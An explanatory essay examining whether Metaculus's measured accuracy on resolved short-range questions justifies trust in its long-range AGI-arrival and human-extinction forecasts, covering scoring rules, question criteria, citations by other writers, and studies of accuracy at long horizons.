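# Does Metaculus's track record validate its long-range AGI forecasts?

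## What Metaculus is and what it asks about AGI and extinction

Metaculus is a website where registered users assign probabilities to future events. It combines their answers into one forecast and scores each participant after the event. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin launched it in 2015 with the data scientist Max Wainwright, and it now operates as a public benefit corporation. Much of the forecasting on the site concerns the near future. For instance, 99 users forecast how full Italy's natural gas stores would be on 15 May 2026. Metaculus lists their combined forecast as 54.7% full and the outcome as 54.26%.

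The site also carries much longer-range questions, including some about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can handle the whole range of reasoning tasks that people can, and one about human extinction before 2100. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the AGI question among the organisation's most cited and presents a decade of measured accuracy as grounds for trusting its forecasts in general. A reader who accepts this is trusting a date for AGI because of results on questions about gas stores and elections. Whether that is reasonable depends a good deal on how the site collects, combines and scores forecasts, and on exactly what its AGI and extinction questions require.

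### From many answers to one forecast

Anyone can sign up for Metaculus, and unlike on a prediction market such as Polymarket, nobody stakes money. On a yes-or-no question, the user picks a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a "when" question, the user spreads probability over a range of dates by combining up to five bell-shaped curves. For example, someone who expects AGI either very soon or after a long stall can center one curve on 2028 and another on 2050. If the range is open-ended, the user can also leave some probability beyond the last date. A forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it.

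The number that Metaculus displays and journalists quote is the community prediction. For a yes-or-no question, it is the median of users' latest forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. A few extreme forecasts therefore have little effect. If three equally weighted users say 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, and it stays at 60% if the lowest forecast drops to 1%. For a date question, the site averages users' whole probability curves, again giving more weight to recent ones, and the headline date is the one with half the averaged curve's probability on each side.

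Metaculus favors recent forecasts by ranking those on a question from oldest to newest and giving the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. Roughly √N people out of N therefore have to update before the displayed forecast moves much. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, that is about 44 people. The large number of forecasters shown beside an AGI forecast includes everyone with a forecast on the question, but the date mostly reflects the recent forecasts.

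Until November 2024 the site maintained another aggregate, the "Metaculus Prediction". Metaculus wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that this version gave more weight to users with better past results, then extremised the combined probability, pushing it towards 0% or 100% to correct for common human forecasting biases. Few visitors saw it on a live question because users had to reach a certain level and spend the site's internal currency to unlock it, according to a comment under *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the same forum. The AGI and extinction figures in circulation today are community predictions, which are not weighted by forecasters' past accuracy.

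Finally, someone has to resolve the question by declaring its outcome under its written criteria, which only the site's administrators can do. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract between the site and its forecasters. If the criteria can't settle the outcome, administrators resolve the question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Neither verdict produces a score, so a question enters the track record only if its criteria can be applied to what happened. Metaculus acknowledges that good wording is harder to write for questions about the more distant future.

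### Scores and calibration

The most common measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so an average well under 0.25 shows that the forecasts were informative.

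On this scale, the Metaculus Prediction, which weights users by skill, scores only slightly better on average than the community prediction. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. The discussion under *exploring metaculus community predictions*, another forum post, gives 0.122 and 0.127 across all questions.

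The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of dates by scoring the whole probability curve. For every date on the scale, it squares the difference between the forecast probability that the event has happened by then and the truth (0 before the event, 1 after it), then adds up the results. Curves concentrated near the true date get lower scores, which are better.

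Metaculus awards points to its users with a logarithmic score rather than either of these measures. Its *Scores FAQ* defines the score as the natural logarithm of the probability the user gave to what happened. For dates, the score uses the height of the user's curve at the true date instead of a probability. Misplaced certainty carries a heavy penalty. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a user's score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

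The score uses a logarithm because this makes the scoring rule proper, which means that users expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. Suppose a user's score were simply the probability they gave to the right answer, and the question were whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast of 17% would score 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% would score 0.80, so users would do better by exaggerating. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

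Metaculus derives the two scores its users see, the Baseline score and the Peer score, from the logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, which for a yes-or-no question means 50%. The Peer score compares it with everybody else's forecasts on the same question, so the Peer scores on any one question add up to zero. Both are averages over the life of the question, weighted by how long each forecast stood. If a question resolves before its scheduled closing date, the remaining time counts as zero in the average. Without that rule, users could game a question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve early only as Yes, by forecasting nearly 100% at the start and lowering their forecasts later.

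When Metaculus defends its record, it usually cites calibration, which is different from a good score. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, those given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. A forecaster can achieve this while knowing almost nothing. If thirty of a hundred questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who knows only that proportion and answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster gives 90% to twenty of the questions, of which eighteen resolve Yes, and 15% to the other eighty, of which twelve resolve Yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better (lower) score of 0.12 by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

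Calibration can also be measured only across many forecasts. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecaster may still be perfectly calibrated, because three in ten such events should not happen. The outcome of one AGI question therefore can't by itself show that the crowd's probabilities were sound.

### The AGI questions

Metaculus has two main questions on when AGI will arrive, and their definitions differ enough that quoting one as if it were the other is a mistake. Both require a single unified system, so a bundle of specialised programs, each good at one test, does not qualify.

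Question 3479, here the weak AGI question, concerns the first "weakly general" system. It sets four tasks that a typical college-educated person could manage:

- The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges exchange text with a human and a machine and try to tell them apart, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an old competition for chatbots.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems. These turn on common sense about what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
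- It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria can resolve the question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote, according to the terms reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020).

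Question 5121, the general AI question, sets a higher bar based on tasks that at least some humans can complete. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of the criteria from March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, which allows images and audio as well as text and in which judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. It must also have general robotic abilities, enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or equivalent, from human-readable instructions. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions across many academic fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Finally, it must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a standard coding benchmark on the first attempt. One demonstration each is enough for the Turing test and the robotics requirement, though Metaculus's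 administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

Both are lists of tests, and neither mentions jobs, economic growth or scientific discovery, which many people have in mind when they ask about AGI. People disagree about how well the tests serve as proxies for those things.

The table gives the most recent values. For dates, the range in brackets runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the crowd's combined curve.

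| Question | Opened | Closing date | Forecasters | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 18 January 2020 | 1 January 2200 | about 1,800 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 – 1 November 2029), as of 26 October 2026 |
| General AI | 23 August 2020 | 24 December 2199, as listed in February 2025 | about 1,900 | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 – October 2036), as of 26 October 2026 |
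| Extinction | 12 November 2017 | 2 January 2100 | about 1,800 | 1%, as of October 2025 |

The AGI values come from Metaculus's list of questions. The opening and closing dates come from its question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

A headline such as "forecasters expect AGI in 2030" gives only the median of a wide distribution. In October 2026 the crowd gave the general AI criteria a one-in-four chance of being met before late March 2028 and a one-in-four chance of still being unmet after October 2036. In February 2025, on the same question, it gave a 1.7% chance that the criteria would not be met by the end of 2199, which includes the possibility that they never are. The median also changes over time, and as recently as March 2026 it was September 2032.

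The lower end of the range for weak AGI, 23 September 2026, was already a month in the past when the site displayed it, so the crowd forecast put a quarter of its probability on dates that had passed without a resolution. This may not be an error. The correct answer is the day a system first met the criteria, which administrators may establish only later, so some users may have believed that a qualifying system already existed. But old forecasts also stay in the average until users update them, so some of that probability may be out of date. The displayed numbers are not enough to separate the two explanations.

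### The extinction question

A user called jzima wrote question 578, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). Forecasters give a single probability rather than a distribution over dates, and the question can resolve as No only when the century ends. A forecast made now therefore has a horizon (the time between forecast and resolution) of more than seventy years.

The community prediction was 1% in October 2025. A January 2025 copy of the page, Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, shows the same median and a range of 0.1% to 8%, when 1,285 people had answered. Here the range reflects disagreement between users. Its upper end is eighty times its lower end. The lower end is also the smallest probability the site accepts, so users who think the true figure is one in a hundred thousand cannot enter it.

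In October 2025, Metaculus gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 33% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before then. A year later, it also listed a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI arrives, based on only 168 forecasters. Rounding may partly explain why the two extinction figures match, but the forecasts should also be compared with caution because, according to the comment under *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, different users answer different questions and their combined answers need not agree.

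## How the forecasts are cited, and three views of their credibility

The case for trusting Metaculus on AGI and extinction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Metaculus's forecasts have been accurate on questions that have resolved.
2. The same crowd and the same method produce its forecasts about AGI and extinction.
3. Those forecasts therefore deserve similar trust.

The conclusion follows only if accuracy also carries over from short horizons to long ones and from familiar subjects to unfamiliar ones, a premise that usually goes unstated. A meteorologist's good record of predicting the next day's rain is weak evidence of how well she would predict the rainfall of 2100. With AGI, both the horizon and the subject change. A question about gas stores runs for a few months and concerns something people measure every day, while the AGI questions may run for decades and concern a technology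 without precedent.

"The same crowd" is also a loose description, since users choose which questions to answer.

### The argument in use

Some writers appeal to the record directly. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, lists Metaculus among its sources in *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, with a note that Metaculus has a "decent track record" on AI. A reader objected that anybody can forecast on Metaculus, so its users are not experts. The editors agreed to reword the article but defended the listing because they thought Metaculus's record compared well with those of many AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Because the editors cite a record on AI in particular, their argument assumes only that accuracy carries over from one kind of AI question to another, though still across a long gap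 in time.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to give educated people without a forecasting background confidence in Metaculus's ability to predict catastrophes, such as a fall of more than 10% in the world's population within five years. Vasco Grilo, who had calculated Brier scores for the site's resolved questions, replied that it was hard to know how reliable such forecasts were because the record did not yet contain long-range data.

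Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, comes close to arguing that Metaculus's track record validates its AGI forecasts. In *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, Roser (2023) writes that the Metaculus forecasters are not AI experts, but that groups can be surprisingly accurate given the right incentives and good feedback, and that Metaculus provides feedback by tracking its users' performance. He then gives their median date for AGI, then 2040. But forecasters get this feedback only when questions resolve, and nobody had received any on a forecast of a date seventeen years away. The chart in Our World in Data's *AI timelines* also shows 315 Metaculus forecasters alongside 812 AI experts, out of 1,128 people in total, although Roser stresses that the experts disagree widely and that the uncertainty is high.

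Other writers cite the Metaculus forecast without explaining why it should be trusted. In April 2025 a columnist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, described gauging the AGI timeline partly by "prediction markets" and cited Metaculus, whose forecast had moved from March 2030 in February to November 2032. Metaculus is not a market, so calling it one gives its forecast the reputation of a different kind of institution. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Metaculus as evidence that short timelines are plausible. It notes that the community's probability of a machine passing a demanding Turing test by 2029, the subject of a bet between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in October 2024.

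Other sources present the track record alongside the forecast without using one to support the other. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported medians of January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for general AI. It explained that the site's scoring encourages accuracy but did not claim that this makes the AGI dates accurate. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, updated in June 2026, mixes forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a forecasting site that runs on play money. It links to both track records and warns that the dates have limited precision. The warning is justified, since the timeline gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but only 78% before 2040, which is impossible if both figures refer to the same event.

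In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an April 2025 review of expert forecasts for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd writes that Metaculus's combined forecasts have proven effective on near-term political and economic events. He does not conclude that this record validates its AGI forecasts. The first version of the review reported that the crowd gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. An update gives those dates as 2029 and 2033 as of February 2026.

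But Todd thinks the question's definition is both too strict and too loose. It includes robotics, which lags behind other AI abilities, but leaves out long projects and new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. He also suspects that the question attracts people unusually interested in AI, and warns that skill at near-term forecasting may not generalise. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lists the review among the references of its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

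### Three views of the AGI forecasts

The strongest argument for relying on Metaculus is that governments and companies have to plan around some expectation about AGI, and the other people who offer dates have weaknesses of their own. The leaders of AI companies see the next systems first, but they also have to raise money. AI researchers understand the technology, but 80,000 Hours recounts that those who answered a 2022 survey didn't expect AI to be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, and it could arguably do so in 2023. Roser adds that people answering such surveys can give very different answers to logically identical questions that are worded differently.

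Metaculus users, by contrast, make numerical forecasts on questions with written criteria, can revise them as news arrives, and lose points when they are wrong. In 2023, Metaculus researchers Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred found that the crowd's forecasts had beaten simple baselines on resolved AI questions.

All this is a reason to consult Metaculus before a pundit whose forecasts haven't been scored. It doesn't establish how much to believe Metaculus, since the best of several poor sources may still be poor. Metaculus's own researchers scored AI questions on topics as varied as laboratory funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields, and cautioned that a good record across them "doesn't guarantee that predictions on any specific AI question will be accurate". They thought that all but very long-term AGI forecasts required accurate knowledge of things such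 as access to hardware to be reliable, and that even this knowledge might not be enough.

By contrast, one user in another Effective Altruism Forum discussion held that Metaculus's forecasts of when AGI will arrive are no more reliable than chance and that people should not defer to them. Grilo's scores gave this view some support. The community prediction on AI questions did about as well as a constant 50% forecast when he scored it six months or more before resolution, though on very few questions.

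This view is unclear because "chance" has an obvious meaning for a yes-or-no question but not for a date. On the general AI question, it might mean spreading probability evenly from now until the end of 2199, which gives a median around 2113 and about a 2% chance of AGI by late 2030. Another user replied that Metaculus was obviously better than an even spread, and probably better than chance at judging whether AGI is ten or twenty years away. Beating the even spread would be a modest achievement, since few people would defend it.

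The advice not to defer has better support than the claim about chance. In October 2022, the Metaculus crowd gave a 29% chance of AGI by 2030, according to a review of AGI timelines by the research group Epoch AI. That same year, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using what 80,000 Hours describes as the same definition. Both groups had good records on near-term questions, yet their forecasts were nearly two decades apart, so a good near-term record isn't enough to tell a reader which AGI forecast to believe. The superforecasters had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* concedes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to AI or to long-range forecasts.

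The same problem arises within Metaculus over time. According to The Decoder, the median forecast for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year. Forecasters should respond to news, and there had been a lot, including GPT-4. But anyone relying on the site's record would have had much the same reason to trust the 2057 date as the 2031 one.

More recent results also give reason to doubt that a forecasting record in one field carries over to AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who are known for forecasting geopolitics, and the general public underestimated that progress most, while AI experts came closer. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", though he adds that some experts don't see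 one. He reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September the AI company OpenAI announced a solution to one. These were not Metaculus's AGI forecasts, and because the errors tended to underestimate progress, readers who know about this bias can adjust for it.

A view between deference and dismissal is that the forecasts are a rough average of what informed people think. The forum user who defended them against the charge that they are no better than chance took this position. On this view, people should form their own picture of AI progress and compare it with the crowd's, rather than simply defer to the crowd, and it is useful to see how the crowd's opinion changes.

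Epoch AI put numbers on this kind of partial trust. Eight staff members each judged how likely five judgement-based forecasts were to be well calibrated on AGI. Epoch rescaled the answers to add up to 1 and averaged them:

| Forecast | Average weight | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra, an AI timelines researcher | 0.17 | 60% |
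| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 0.08 | 40% |

The 0.23 is Metaculus's share of trust among five sources, not the probability that Metaculus is right. The shares would add up to 1 even if all five sources were unreliable. Individual staff members gave Metaculus between 0.14 and 0.40. Epoch says Metaculus and Samotsvety got high weights because its staff knew both and trusted their forecasting, but it notes that the accuracy of Metaculus users on long-term AI questions is unclear. Samotsvety also chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. Nearly two thirds of the weight went to these two groups, which are known mainly for their records on other questions. This moderate position therefore also relies on the unstated premise, though less heavily.

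The exact weight given to Metaculus hardly mattered in this case. Epoch converted each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and took a weighted geometric mean, which gave a combined 57% chance of AGI by 2050. Removing Metaculus and scaling up the other weights lowers that to about 55%, because the most heavily weighted forecasts already agreed. Such agreement is more reassuring the more independently the forecasters reached it.

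### The 2026 dispute over extinction probabilities

In September 2026 a similar public disagreement arose over the risk of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a percentage implies expertise and evidence. He argued that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold accepted that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but thought it irresponsible to publish this estimate.

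The objection may still apply to Metaculus, even though its figure comes from a crowd that the site scores. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that pooling doesn't help because combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. That is too strong as a general rule, since a median can cancel errors that fall on both sides of the truth if the individual forecasts contain some information. But a median can't remove an error that most forecasters share, and on extinction there are no past outcomes that would reveal such an error.

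In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) explains why the usual remedy for vague punditry fails for forecasts of human extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made forecasting tournaments well known, tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Metaculus's extinction question has the measure and the deadline, but if the answer is Yes, nobody will be left to check the forecasts.

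Harford describes a partial solution to this problem, a project involving Tetlock. In it, AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of different sizes, starting with a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, and the smaller disasters can provide feedback on the forecasts. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Trusting the forecasts about the largest disasters still requires assuming that skill at predicting small ones carries over.

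Harford also doubts that trading such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He recalls a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even if its forecast was accurate, the company was planning for the wrong product.

Gold's and Shendruk's objections apply to reassuring numbers as much as to alarming ones. Metaculus's 1% chance of extinction by 2100 covers every cause over more than seventy years, but is less than a tenth of Hubinger's figure for AI alone over ten years. Someone who trusts the crowd because of its record has to conclude that Hubinger is far too pessimistic, but someone who thinks such numbers have no basis can't cite the 1% as evidence against his estimate.

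Whether to rely on Metaculus's long-range forecasts, give them some weight or ignore them depends partly on whether the site's accuracy on resolved questions carries over to distant ones about AGI and extinction. It also depends on whether the site's incentives and question wording encourage accurate answers to those distant questions, since forecasters may wait decades for a score and the AGI criteria may not match what readers mean by AGI.

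## Whether accuracy on settled questions carries over to distant ones

Very few of Metaculus's long-range forecasts can be scored yet, so its accuracy over long horizons is hard to measure directly. Of the 2,337 resolved questions in the data Vasco Grilo downloaded from the site in March 2023, only eight had opened early enough for anyone to score the crowd's forecast from five years before the outcome. Metaculus was then less than eight years old, so it could hardly have had many more. Its recent accuracy work doesn't supply the missing long-range evidence. The 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, which compared AI forecasters with skilled humans, were all due to resolve between January and May of that year.

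Judging the AGI and extinction forecasts by a track record requires extrapolating, either from Metaculus's short-range questions or from other people's long-range forecasts.

### The measured record

The table gives the community prediction's scores in early 2023. Lower scores are better, and the last column shows what a forecaster with no information would score. The first four rows are Brier scores and the fifth is a CRPS, the equivalent for dates and other quantities.

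| Questions | Point of scoring | Community prediction | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no questions | Average over the question's life | 0.126 | 0.25 |
| All yes-or-no questions | At resolution | 0.092 | 0.25 |
| AI, yes-or-no, one site category | Average over the question's life | 0.237 | 0.25 |
| AI, yes-or-no, four categories (64 questions) | Average over the question's life | 0.207 | 0.25 |
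| AI, dates and quantities (88 questions) | Average over the question's life | 0.096 | 0.172 |

The gap between the first two rows comes entirely from timing. A crowd forecasting whether a bill will pass by December knows far more in the final week than it did in spring. If it forecasts 60% for the first half of the period and 95% for the second half, and the bill passes, it scores 0.0025 at resolution but about 0.08 on average. In 2023 the site's track record page showed the score at resolution unless a visitor changed the setting. That score makes the crowd look too accurate for judging AGI forecasts, because today's AGI forecasts are not last-minute ones. The average has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it includes the easy final weeks.

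The two yes-or-no figures for AI differ because they cover different questions. Grilo used the site's "Artificial intelligence" category, where he could calculate Brier scores for only 33 questions, while Metaculus's reply pooled four AI-related categories. On Grilo's narrower set, the crowd did slightly worse than the 0.232 it would have scored by predicting 36.5%, the share of questions that resolved Yes, every time.

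Metaculus objected, with some justification, to the description of its AI record as "near chance". Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average on questions whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%, so a mediocre score may only mean that the questions were hard. When the researchers simulated outcomes for their 64 questions on the assumption that the crowd was perfectly calibrated, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The data are thus compatible with perfect calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out a fair amount of miscalibration.

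The last row is the most favourable and the most relevant to AGI, because forecasters answer the AGI questions with dates. Metaculus found less than a 0.1% chance that luck alone had put the crowd ahead of the baseline. However, the baseline spreads probability evenly over the range a question allows, so it is easier to beat when that range is wider. A Metaculus researcher added in the discussion that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst-scoring questions of this kind. For a date question, this means the crowd's probability curve covered too narrow a range of dates.

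Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar pattern in a prize tournament on AI that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Of the 111 questions, 69 had resolved. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and zero is what a forecaster would get by spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. The skill-weighted Metaculus Prediction averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. The crowd knew something about AI, but either it knew less than it did about other subjects or the AI questions were harder.

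### Too few long questions, and an unrepresentative selection

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of eight events, but such events happen only 70% of the time. The chance that at least seven of the eight happen is 8 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3 + 0.7⁸, or about 26%, so this badly overconfident forecaster would look well calibrated about one time in four. With eighty events, the chance that seventy or more happen is less than one in a thousand.

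Eight long-range questions may not amount to eight separate tests. Charles Dillon, who studied forecasting horizons for Rethink Priorities, points out that long-range forecasts tend to go wrong for shared reasons, as when the pandemic upset predictions made in 2015 on many topics. AI forecasts seem especially prone to this, since someone who misjudges the overall speed of progress will err in the same direction on many questions.

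The record of resolved long-range questions is also skewed toward events that happened early, an effect statisticians call censoring. A question about when something will happen resolves only once it happens, and a question about whether it will happen before 2050 can usually resolve early only as Yes.

Scoring only resolved questions can give a worse forecaster the better record. For example, a perfectly calibrated crowd might have given, in 2020, a median arrival date of 2030 for each of ten technologies, of which perhaps three had arrived by 2026. All three came years before their medians, so anyone who scored only the resolved questions would conclude that the crowd expects progress to be too slow. If the crowd had instead given a median of 2025 for each, the same three arrivals would look like good forecasts. The seven technologies still missing after that date would not count, even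 though they show that the crowd was wrong about the ten as a group.

An average over resolved questions leaves out those that are still open. An evaluation can correct for this by scoring the probability the crowd gave in 2020 to each technology arriving by the end of 2025, and counting every question still open then as No.

### Accuracy at longer horizons

Over the horizons checked so far, accuracy falls only slightly as the horizon lengthens. Dillon scored the community prediction on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions. Forecasts made less than a year before resolution had a Brier score of 0.151, and those in two longer bands scored 0.167 and 0.169. Calibration worsened more visibly. In forecasts made more than a year ahead, events happened less often than the crowd had predicted, although few of those forecasts assigned high probabilities. If the same bias affects the AGI questions, the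 crowd's dates are too early.

Dillon also examined PredictionBook, an older site with more long-range data. Its forecasts made more than five years ahead scored better than those made within a year, at 0.140 against 0.162. The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future, since it would be odd if they could predict it better than the near future.

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav found that forecasts on a single question generally became more accurate as its resolution date approached. But longer-running questions on Metaculus did no worse than shorter ones, with a correlation of −0.01 between a question's duration and its Brier score. Both results can hold because some questions are easier than others. It is easier to predict whether the world will have more than eight billion people in ten years than who will win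 a football match on Saturday, even though each forecast gets easier as its date approaches.

Grilo found much the same in a larger sample of 1,374 questions, where the correlation between question length and Brier score was 0.01. This is the best evidence from Metaculus itself that accuracy carries over, because if the crowd's forecasts became useless on longer questions, Brier scores should have risen with length. Prieto also found no clear difference in accuracy between AI questions with horizons under a year and those with horizons of about two years.

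But these correlations can't settle the matter. They compare different questions, so they don't show how much harder a given question would be if its date were further off. They also leave out unresolved questions and cover a short stretch of time. In niplav's data, every Metaculus forecast was made less than four years before its question resolved. niplav tried to estimate how far ahead the site's forecasts become no better than guesses, and got 3.6 years with one method and about 5 × 10²⁰ years with another, so the data evidently can't determine that limit.

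In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, but learned little from them about long-range accuracy. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it's unclear whether a machine that was good only at IQ tests would count. Few forecasters had stated probabilities, and simple baselines for comparison were rare. The research on superforecasters couldn't help much either, because most forecasts in the tournament that identified them had horizons of one to six months. Metaculus avoids several of these defects, so its AGI questions may eventually provide some of the evidence that Muehlhauser couldn't find.

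The strongest evidence for skill at long range comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All the forecasts could be scored by 2022.

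Error grew slowly with distance. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the Brier score on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, so moving from a 5-year horizon to a 25-year one added roughly 0.04 and 0.10. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, with average scores of 0.034 and 0.057, but not on borders. Specialists on nuclear proliferation, and both groups on borders, still beat a rule that gave every case the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time.

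So people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead with skill, but it is difficult to apply this finding to AGI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly and have known warning signs, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success. A forecaster in 1997 could see which countries had weapons programmes, and most of the countries on the list stayed as they were over the next 25 years. The arrival of AGI, by contrast, would be a one-off change in a fast-moving field. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly on a coarse scale that led them to set 65% of their probabilities at zero.

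### From ordinary questions to questions about AI

A change of subject may affect accuracy as much as a longer horizon does, and more results are available on it. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and some nearer-term developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025.

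Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts on AI gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Yet over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't underestimate all new technology.

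In Todd's October 2026 scoring, superforecasters and the public again underestimated AI progress the most, and the misses were large. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI agents would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the agents reached that level in April. Experts could also be far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. However, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Their errors were about what AI can do, which is also the subject of the AGI questions.

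Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose typical respondent was a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040. The respondents' median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close to the results.

AI forecasting systems provide a cleaner test, because the same system can answer both kinds of question. Alexander reports that by November 2026 the best of them matched or beat top humans on ordinary questions, including in a Metaculus competition, but had underestimated AI progress. As another failure of transfer, he cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding from about a year earlier that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen to the economy if a given party wins an election.

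None of these groups is the Metaculus crowd, and it would be unfair to attribute the superforecasters' errors to Metaculus users, who expected AGI much sooner. Rose Hadshar's account of the tournament's AI questions allows a fairly close comparison. In October 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an AI system that could pass a set of tests was 2060. The tests resembled those in Metaculus's general AI question, but included the game *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of robotics. Metaculus users gave a median of 2040 for the version with robotics, which is probably harder.

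One team in the tournament suggested deferring somewhat to Metaculus because of its "solid track record of accuracy", but the superforecasters also had such a record.

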